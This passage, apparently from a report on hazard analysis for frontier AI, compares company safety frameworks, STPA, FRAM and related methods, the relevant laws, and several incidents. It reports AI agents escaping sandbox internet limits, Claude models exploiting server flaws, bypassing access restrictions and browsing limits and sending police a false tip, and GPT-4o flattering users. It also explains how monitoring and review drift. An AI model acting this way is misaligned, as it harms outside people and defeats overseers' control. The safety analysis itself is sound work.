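|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 1st |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 2nd |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 4th |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 3rd |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 7th |

The two reviews rank the companies in roughly the same order, although they measure different things. SaferAI's scores measure how far the documents fall short of an ideal that its own researchers helped to define and call aspirational. Still, a company that adopted the best practice from any existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could do much better without inventing new practices. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%, and publishes its reasons for every score so that readers can check them.

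Neither review can establish what happens inside a company. In 2022, Anthropic published research in which testers looked for any kind of harm instead of following a list. SaferAI did not count this research because its review covers only frameworks. Anthropic may have continued the practice or dropped it. xAI, by contrast, promised in its framework to share test results, but released its model Grok 4 without the document that usually contains them. The scores also go out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that SaferAI had assessed.

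The documents can also understate what a company will do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found weaker commitments to pause development, or none, at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Over the next three months, however, OpenAI paused twice.

### Three methods applied to a generic AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to build a model of a company and analysed it for hazards, rather than scoring the documents. The company, which uses AI agents to write and change its own software, is generic, so the findings are not claims about any real one. They defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent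 serious harm.

They assumed that the company had good safeguards, including restricted access, automated monitoring, human review of code and a process for handling incidents. They then asked three versions of the question "What could still go wrong?" and used a different method to answer each.

**STECA** (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is for systems that exist only as a description. Analysts note who is supposed to control what, and with what feedback. They then check whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate. AI companies don't publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from safety frameworks, companies' reports on their models, and the law. They recorded anything missing from these sources as a gap, except practices so common that nobody would bother to write them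 down.

The study found about 50 points where the published structure was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents contain a fair amount about monitoring and access but much less about who sets the policies. Four actions had no named person or team to carry them out. The second column of the table gives a plausible result of each gap, not a finding of the study.

| Action with no named owner | What could follow |
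|---|---|
| Keeping the rules on access up to date | Exceptions pile up because nobody reviews them together |
| Assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter | Each team assumes that another has covered a risk |
| Pausing, restricting or redirecting the AI | Staff lose time finding out who may give the order |
| Reporting incidents | A report goes out late, or two teams send different ones |

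The documents name an executive who can let staff use a model temporarily before a full audit, but nobody who can restrict its use afterwards. The same executive can presumably withdraw the permission, so this may be only an omission from the documents. But restricting a model's use means taking a tool away from colleagues who have come to depend on it, which is easy to put off when it is nobody's job.

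A gap found in this way means that the public sources did not provide the missing element, even when taken together. The companies may well have assigned responsibility for all four actions internally. Carlucci and colleagues treat the lack of public information as a finding in itself, which is most convincing for the second row of the table. California law requires the assessments and summaries in that row, so outsiders should be able to check who is responsible for them.

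The **STPA** analysis followed the steps described in the first section. The analysts named six losses and eight hazards, and drew a control structure in which a safety team oversees the engineers and the agents, the engineers direct the agents, and both engineers and agents change the company's code. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do. If that happens, the company must notice and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle.

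One of the unsafe control actions is that the safety team stops an agent only after it has done harm. The analysts wrote several loss scenarios for this. In one, the team sees the need to act, but the company's procedure for deciding takes too long. In another, the warning waits in a queue. In both cases, the monitoring and the stop command work, and the people are competent. Each safeguard would do well if tested alone, because the fault lies in the total time they take together.

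FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) is a method for studying how a well-designed system can get worse through ordinary use. Its developer, Erik Hollnagel, assumed that work always varies a little, for example because people are hurried or instructions are vague. Each variation may be harmless alone, but several can combine to cause harm. Analysts divide the work into functions and describe each by up to six aspects: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, what it uses up, what regulates it, and its timing. Then they look for places where one function's output feeds into another.

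Carlucci and colleagues mapped six functions. Engineers direct the agents, the agents write code, reviewers accept or reject it, and monitors watch the agents. The other two functions provide the computing infrastructure and set the company's policies. They used the map to identify four ways sound controls could drift.

The first begins with the policies, which shape all four other activities. Over several months, managers grant a few more exceptions, drop alert rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but managers make them all under the same pressures, so the safeguards weaken together in a slow common-cause failure. Suppose that monitoring misses 10% of harmful changes and that reviewers independently miss 10% of the changes that monitoring misses. One in 100 harmful changes gets through. If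 both figures rise to 20%, four in 100 get through, although nobody has switched off a safeguard or made an obvious mistake.

The second happens suddenly, when the company replaces its model with a better one. The agents' behaviour changes, but the monitors remain adjusted to the old model until someone updates them.

The third takes longer. Agents read the company's existing code before they write more. As their share of it grows, they also write more of the tests and documentation that reviewers use to judge new work. If the agents consistently miss some kind of problem, the tests gradually come to miss it too. The last arises in review itself. An agent submits its code with an explanation, and a reviewer who has read the explanation tends to check whether the code matches it rather than whether the code is safe. Carlucci and colleagues point out that this would affect even a careful reviewer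 with plenty of time.

None of the four patterns is a failure as reliability engineers use the word, and none would show up in a benchmark of the model. But nobody knows how common they are. FRAM is meant for work that analysts can observe, and these analysts had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to go. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that tries to avoid oversight. The analysts dropped two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was a matter of ordinary software quality control.

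The analysts used language models to suggest loss scenarios and patterns, and they warn that other analysts might have produced a different list. They chose not to rank their findings, because estimating severity and likelihood would require data that companies don't publish. A later section covers attempts to calculate such probabilities anyway. A company could settle much of this quickly from its own records, for instance by counting its exceptions to the access rules and checking how old they are.

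### What the laws require

Two sets of rules now refer to safety frameworks. One comes from the EU, whose AI Act places legal obligations on makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. Companies can show that they meet these obligations by signing a Code of Practice. Under the Code, a company must always treat four risk areas as systemic: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It must also list the other risks that its model could pose, drawing on what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents, and decide which of them are systemic. For each systemic risk, the company writes scenarios and models how the harm could come about.

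This is the closest the law comes to requiring a hazard analysis for general-purpose models. The Code does not prescribe any particular method, such as STPA or FMEA, so how thorough the search is depends on the company and on how strictly the EU's AI Office examines the result. Companies submit their frameworks to that office, so a signatory could have sent it a far more detailed analysis than it has published.

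California's SB 53 is closer to the threshold approach. It requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident, in one of several ways the law lists. It does not require developers to look for other kinds of harm.

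SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Developers must send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. These fines could also encourage vague promises, since a company is less likely to break a promise to "consider" something than a promise to do it.

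Carlucci and colleagues add that neither set of rules would reveal much about drift. A framework that accurately describes sound safeguards when it is published can be misleading a year later. They suggest that companies regularly report figures such as how much agent activity they monitor, how long they take to act on an alert, and how much code each reviewer has to check. Companies would show auditors all the data but publish only totals, because the details could help an attacker.

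### Safety cases and OpenAI's September pause

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety cases are an established practice in safety-critical industries, but that the debate about using them for the most capable AI models is new. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal that AI developers use them to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or release.

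According to Stelling and colleagues, the argument for a very capable model usually takes one of three forms: the model is not able to do serious harm, safeguards would prevent the harm even if it were able to, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. Astra's Critical rating shows why the first form is becoming harder to use. Once a model can break into well-protected systems without help, the company has to rely on its safeguards or on the model's behaviour.

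In a safety case, a company argues that it has dealt with every hazard on a list. A hazard that nobody thought of will be missing from the list, and the case may look just as convincing without it. Mylius concludes that no safety case can offer a high level of assurance unless a systematic search for hazards comes first.

OpenAI turned to safety cases after an incident. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training used a configuration fault to reach an outside chatbot, despite being meant to have no internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report based on OpenAI's account, monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The job ran for another two and a half hours before it was stopped. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

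This closely resembles the "too late" stop command that Carlucci and colleagues had described in June. Their description was hardly a prediction, since analysts check in every STPA whether each command could come too late. But the check is useful because it directs attention to the part of the sequence that took longest, whereas a better detector would have saved at most 15 minutes.

OpenAI has addressed the delay in two ways. A central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The central system shortens only the time after someone has decided to stop the model. The automatic stop removes the need for that decision, which matters more if staff spent those hours deciding what to do, as they may have. Automatic stops add the hazard of false alarms, which STPA would list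 under commands given when they should not be. If false alarms keep interrupting expensive training, staff will be under pressure to make the alarm less sensitive, which is how the first of Carlucci's four patterns begins.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, during the pause. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

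Some of the detail fills gaps that Carlucci and colleagues had found in the public record. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary of the guidelines, senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem undermines the safety case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every run that relies on that case. The documents now name people who can stop a training run, but the corresponding gap Carlucci and colleagues found concerned models that staff already use.

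Someone from another team must also look for holes in the argument and give an independent view of the risk in a "dissent report", which the training team has to answer. Of everything OpenAI has published, this comes closest to a search for hazards that does not start from a list. It gives one person a reason to disagree and a right to a reply, which is more than reviewers in the 2022 interviews often had. How much this person finds will depend on who they are, because writing a dissent report doesn't by itself take them through every command and every piece of feedback, as an STPA does.

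OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also required a safety review before staff could start using a research model, and another before release. The document sets out four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it does not yet think that training alone can prevent harm. A hazard analysis would examine whether the layers share a weakness, and OpenAI may have done such an analysis. The incident shows that monitoring could still work after isolation had failed.

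*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is a strength on most benchmarks, but whatever procedure the staff were following, they treated it as a possible cause of harm, as a hazard analyst would.

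Outsiders may soon be able to see more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced that four research organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported these dates in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, by 31 January 2027.

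## What accidents and incidents show

Safety frameworks describe what a company plans to do. After an accident, investigators can sometimes establish what it did, including which risks its staff had considered beforehand. Three cases are documented well enough to examine in this way. The oldest is a road death in 2018, which a federal agency investigated with access to the company's data. The other two concern AI models, and the companies wrote the main accounts.

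### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. An employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

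| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, but not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
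| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

No sensor failed, and the system detected her in time to stop. But whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was steadily crossing the road. It also predicted each object's movement from a goal typical of its class. It expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane, and it gave unknown objects no goal. The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

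The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the system to hold back hard braking for one second while the software checked the danger or the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when this second began. When it ended, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

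The one-second pause was only part of the problem, because Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, even without the pause, the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 miles per hour under this limit, and at a little over 20 under the limit Uber adopted after the crash, which is four times as high.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car's emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

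That left the operator to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. Uber had put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

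### What Uber had tested, and what it had asked

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. By the calculation in the section on benchmarks, even 50,000 runs without a death would be compatible with about one death per 17,000 runs. The calculation also assumes that every run tested the same system, but Uber had changed its crews and was still developing the software.

Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say why, but a company that looked only at this record would have had more reason to worry about its cars braking needlessly than braking too late.

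Analysts using STPA consider both when braking would be hazardous and when not braking would be. Uber's one-second pause shows that somebody had considered needless braking. For the case where the system doesn't brake, Uber relied on the operator to be watching the road. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately recognised how readily people stop watching an automated system that seldom fails. Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager, and it had given those duties to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management.

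Some people at Uber knew about the hazard. The training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. But the software's design did not allow for them. A hazard analysis that brought the trainers and the software engineers together would have had a good chance of exposing the mismatch.

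### CAST, the method for accidents that have already happened

Leveson's method for investigating accidents is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). It uses the same accident model as STPA and the same kind of control structure, but starts from a loss that has occurred. Investigators set out the events without judging them and draw the control structure as it was then. For each controller, from the software up to the regulator, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had, and why that action seemed right at the time. They then look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as lost information or gradual change, and recommend improvements.

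The NTSB did not carry out a CAST, but its findings supply much of the material for one.

| Controller | Responsibility | What the investigation found |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Keep the car clear of people | It lost the record of her movement at every reclassification |
| Operator | Watch the road and take over | She was looking down, and no alert told her that the system was holding back the brakes |
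| Supervisors | Make sure that operators pay attention | They had video of the operators but rarely watched it |
| Uber's managers | Control the risk of testing on public roads | They had given up the Volvo's braking and the second operator, with no safety plan to show what protection remained |
| State of Arizona | Oversee testing | It asked for no safety statement if a person was in the car |

The fourth row is typical of what analysts look for in a CAST. Uber had a sensible reason for each decision, even for removing the second operator, since a new tablet had simplified that operator's work. Together with the one-second pause, these decisions left one person's attention as the only safeguard in the last seconds before the crash.

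The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. CAST does not name a probable cause, because a company might respond by replacing the person and keeping the system. Uber had already treated distraction as a disciplinary matter. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its occasional video checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. A CAST analysis would treat those 18 cases as feedback about the job itself, which required people to watch a road for hours while a machine drove. The difference between the methods is limited, though, since most of the NTSB's analysis concerns the company and the regulators.

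After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo's built-in automatic braking on, removed the one-second pause, went back to two operators, installed cameras to warn inattentive operators, and set up a safety department. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but it was testing at up to 25 miles per hour instead of 45.

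### An update that users liked too much

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

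A second statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. During training, the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

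Before the release, OpenAI had put the model through four kinds of checks. It generally did well on automated tests of ability and behaviour, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Safety tests dealt mostly with users who set out to do harm. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. The only reservations came from experts who spent time talking to it, some of whom said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial had responded well.

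The company had trained the model partly on users' approval and then measured users' approval in the trial, so a model that had learned to flatter because users approved of flattery would pass for the same reason. This is a common-cause failure of the kind that two similar language models on a hospital ward might share.

Someone doing a hazard analysis would ask when any feedback could be misleading, which here means asking when users would approve of an answer that harms them. People at OpenAI had asked something close to this. They had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, and researchers there were working on emotional reliance. But this work had not become part of the release process. There were also public tests for sycophancy, including a benchmark that Ren and colleagues used in their 2024 comparison.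 OpenAI could therefore have discovered the hazard with existing methods, but it needed a rule that no model could be released until someone had tested it for sycophancy.

OpenAI also lacked a way to weigh a tester's unease against favourable measurements. "Slightly off" is a vague objection, and OpenAI does not say how many testers raised it, or how often similar remarks had preceded updates that turned out well. The company has since committed to blocking a release on such qualitative evidence even when the measurements look good, and it planned to add sycophancy tests to the release process.

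### A test that reached real people

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which the company's Claude models did things on real websites that they should not have done. In some, a model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, a model submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

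Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it came to a page on a police website about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the witness form with an invented sighting. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and the police called the delay unacceptable.

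Testing missed a problem in Tempe and at OpenAI, but in this case the test itself caused the problem. The people who set it up had considered that a model could do damage on a live website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

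An analyst who began from the loss instead of a list of forbidden actions might have got further. Suppose the loss is that someone outside the company acts on false information. Any message that reaches a real organisation is then a possible hazard, however harmless the form looks, and the obvious constraint is that nothing the model writes may leave the test. Engineers could enforce this by blocking submissions or using copies of websites, though this would make the test less realistic. The analyst would also ask how soon anyone would notice a breach like this one, which the logs had recorded in July.

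No public evidence shows whether Anthropic had analysed the hazards of this test beyond writing the instructions. Afterwards, it went further than adding forms to the list and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. OpenAI similarly cut its training runs off from the internet after its pause in September.

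### Hindsight and selection

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. The question about the inattentive operator looks obvious now, but in 2017 it would have been one of dozens on a list, and Uber's managers might have given it a low priority. The right question about a police form is just as easy to think of after reading about one.

A fairer test counts only what people had said, written or built into their procedures before the event. Uber trained its operators for pedestrians who cross anywhere, OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy, and Anthropic had forbidden several harmful actions on websites. All three companies had thought of the hazard or something close to it. The cases are therefore weak evidence that a hazard analysis would have discovered anything new, but better evidence that nobody had turned a known hazard into a requirement,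 with a check and a person responsible for both. STPA and FMEA can help a company do that if it acts on the results.

Studying only accidents also creates a selection problem. If 90 of 100 companies do no hazard analysis, and one company in ten has an accident in both groups, nine of the ten accidents will happen at companies without hazard analysis. Somebody who studied only the accidents might conclude that the analysis prevents them, although in this example it makes no difference. To learn anything about prevention, researchers would also need to study the companies that had no accident. The three cases do not include this comparison. OpenAI, for example, explains how it reviewed an update that it withdrew, but not how the same process had worked for the updates that it kept.

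Which incidents become public also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers earlier, more serious cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents. It later checked some records that this scan had missed and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter had picked out, and the search found no other case of similar severity.

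Anthropic published that result on 9 September, less than three weeks before it found the false police tip. The tip was less serious and of a different kind, so it does not contradict the result, but it shows how much a count of incidents depends on what the searchers are looking for. Using Claude to review Claude's own records may also leave a shared blind spot. Even so, a company that had not searched would have had no incidents to report and would have looked safer.

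### The 737 MAX

Aircraft makers have used hazard analysis for decades, and regulators require it. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft nevertheless crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both aircraft had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. On each flight, false readings from a single sensor activated the program, and it kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

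Boeing had considered unintended activation of MCAS in its safety assessment, but rated the effect in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Indonesian investigators found that, because of this rating, Boeing did not have to analyse the failure by FMEA and fault tree, which were required only for the two higher levels. Boeing tested its assumption about pilots in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the movement of the tail, not the sensor fault that caused it. On the real flights, the sensor fault also set off several warnings, and the crews had to work out what was happening while the warnings were going off.

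Boeing, like Uber, relied on a person as a safeguard without establishing how people would behave in the real situation. Boeing did this despite having a formal process that was supposed to prevent it, which Uber lacked. A team can evidently ask the right question and still record the wrong answer. A wrong severity rating is particularly harmful because the rating determines how closely people examine the hazard afterwards.

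Neither the two crashes nor the one in Tempe can show whether hazard analysis works. Fatal accidents are very rare among the millions of airline flights each year, but airlines also have strict regulation, trained crews and careful maintenance, so nobody can tell from the accident rate how much hazard analysis contributes.

Because the assessment was written down, investigators could trace the error to a particular assumption about pilots, and other manufacturers could check whether they had made the same one. At Uber, investigators had to infer the company's assumptions from the design of the car. STPA might have prevented the crashes, because analysts using it list hazardous commands without giving credit for safeguards such as an alert pilot. The crashes are not a fair test of this, though, since anyone who applies STPA to them now already knows about the sensor. A fair test would require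 analysts to examine a system without knowing what had gone wrong with it.

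## Whether hazard analysis finds the hazards: trials and experiments

An ML researcher evaluating a hazard analysis would want to know its recall (the share of the system's real hazards it found) and its precision (the share of its findings that were real). Recall is harder to measure because it requires a complete list of the hazards, which is what the analysis is meant to produce. Researchers can partly get around this by choosing a system whose flaws were discovered later and giving it to analysts who haven't heard about them. Most of the trials described here concern STPA.

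### Google's pilot

Google tried STPA on the reliability of its online services. Mylius cites a 2021 report on the pilot, written by Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas of MIT. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a system that was already running. Falzone and Thomas estimate that doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Mylius also quotes this as "at least 4 other major incidents". If "other" is correct, the engineers may have known about one incident when they began.

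The estimate is a judgement about what would have happened, made by people who were not neutral. Thomas helped to develop STPA, and *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) lists Google among the organisations he has advised. The estimate also omits the total number of incidents. Four out of five would be an excellent result, but four out of forty would mean that the analysis missed 90% of them.

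Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, give a fuller account of how the company uses the method. Their main example is a program that lowers a service's quota of computing resources when the service uses less than its share. This is hazardous if the service needs more than the reduced quota. Google's engineers had worked hard on the rule for adjusting quotas, but they understood less well how the program got its usage figures, which came from several sources through a complicated calculation. In 2021 the figures for one critical service were too low. The program delayed the quota cut for several weeks to give people time to intervene, but it never notified anyone, and the cut caused a significant outage.

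STPA has analysts ask about missing feedback, so it could well have led them to the missing notification. But the outage would have led them there too, and the article uses the case as an illustration rather than a test. Falzone and Treynor Sloss also report that Google has since found hundreds of scenarios in its most complex systems, with a few engineer-weeks per analysis, and dealt with them before they caused outages. Because Google dealt with them first, nobody can find out which of the scenarios would have happened.

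The article describes successes but gives no count of the hazards that the analysis missed. Google could still measure recall from now on by having someone outside the team check, after each outage in an analysed system, whether the analysis had listed the cause.

### Blind trials in nuclear power and aviation

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, compared six methods of hazard analysis for digital controls in nuclear plants. Its project manager, Ray Torok, explained why to advisers of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in a meeting transcribed in *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). Plant engineers had complained that the traditional methods worked less well on digital equipment than they would like. Torok also hoped to save effort. An FMEA of every component might run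 to 1,000 pages, and he guessed that an analysis that started from the harms could take 100.

One part of the work was a blind test, in which analysts had to find the cause of a real event without knowing what the event was. *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018) presents the System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The system was an emergency pump, driven by a steam turbine, that forces water into a reactor. No component failed in the event. Judging by Thomas's charts, the turbine's controller received its start signal only when the steam valve was already 17% open, and the turbine sped up until it reached its automatic shutdown limit.

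The STPA analysts did identify this problem. Under the command to open the turbine's other valve further, they had written that the start signal might come too late because a switch was set too high. They listed 14 specific causes under the same heading, including a corrupted signal and a faulty sensor. An engineer who did not know which had happened would have had to check them all, and they covered only one kind of flaw in one command. That much checking may be worth doing to keep a reactor safe, but researchers who run a trial should report how much is needed.

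One event is also a very small test, since a method that finds only half of such flaws would pass it half the time. According to NRC's *Minutes of the ACRS DI&C Subcommittee Meeting* (2015), EPRI found that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several, including STPA and two kinds of FMEA. That conclusion is more modest than the slide's heading, "STPA identified the problem", might suggest. Clark (2019) describes how Sandia National Laboratories responded to EPRI's finding by building a procedure from parts of STPA and fault tree analysis.

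More comparisons come from aviation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) summarises 60 uses and evaluations of the method, three of which are especially relevant here.

| System | How the comparison worked | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Engine control for large aircraft (2014) | Rolls-Royce applied STPA after the standard analyses, independent reviews and two years of flight tests | STPA found a catastrophic failure that the earlier work had missed, and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour |
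| Drone that avoids other aircraft (2017) | Separate expert teams used STPA and functional hazard analysis, a standard aviation method | The standard method missed most of the dangerous coordination problems |
| Cooling system (2020) | Separate expert teams used STPA, fault trees and FMEA, without knowing about real incidents | Only STPA found the design flaws behind the incidents |

The engine control is the most persuasive of the three, because the hazard its STPA found turned out to be real. Other engine controls with the same purpose went into service without an STPA. One of them twice shut down both of an aircraft's engines unexpectedly, in the way the STPA had predicted years before. The changes made after the second event matched the ones the analysts had proposed.

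STPA may not deserve all the credit for finding it. Rolls-Royce's analysts were taking a second look at a finished design, and a second look often finds something whatever the method. A fairer comparison would have given another team the same number of hours for a second FMEA.

The drone study has a problem with its answer key. The standard method covered none of the scenarios in five categories, which held about 45% of the total. In the other four categories, it missed 55%. It therefore found

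0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25

or about a quarter of them. But STPA had supplied the scenarios that the standard method was supposed to find, so STPA could hardly have missed any. If the other team had found hazards that STPA overlooked, this percentage would not have shown it. In ML, this would be like one of the competing models writing the answers to the benchmark.

The cooling-system trial had a better answer key, because it came from real incidents. The teams worked separately and did not know about the incidents. But the trial again covered only one system, and Thomas (2020) says in his slides about it that he selected the STPA results to show the main differences between the methods. That makes sense in teaching material, but readers can't tell from the selection how much else each team found.

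The summary of 60 lists no flaw that another method found and STPA missed. Such flaws probably exist, since EPRI concluded that analysts need several methods. Thomas and Van Houdt describe their table as a selection, and companies seldom have a reason to publish an analysis that went badly.

### What aviation experts thought of STPA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored Thomas and Van Houdt's own study, which was larger. About 20 experts from the FAA, NASA and other aviation bodies learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard analyses. More than 80% of the experts had worked in certification and safety assessment. They learned only afterwards about safety events and weaknesses that had come to light when the systems were in use.

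This was a good design for measuring recall, but the report gives no figure for it. It states that participants found real flaws that teams using the standard methods had overlooked, but not how many people found each flaw, how many flaws they all missed, or how many findings were false alarms. The published numbers come from an opinion survey. On every question, more than two-thirds of respondents favoured STPA, and all participants who answered thought it gave them a stronger way to identify assumptions about people and automation.

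The opinions are still some evidence, because these were experienced people and some of them had written the questions before the group reviewed STPA. Their view of the Boeing 737 MAX is weaker evidence. Most believed that STPA would catch its problems more reliably than current practice does, but the group had already discussed the crashes at length, and some answered without having attended the whole discussion. Thomas wrote the report with one of the project's two sponsors at the FAA, so nobody independent of the project reported its results.

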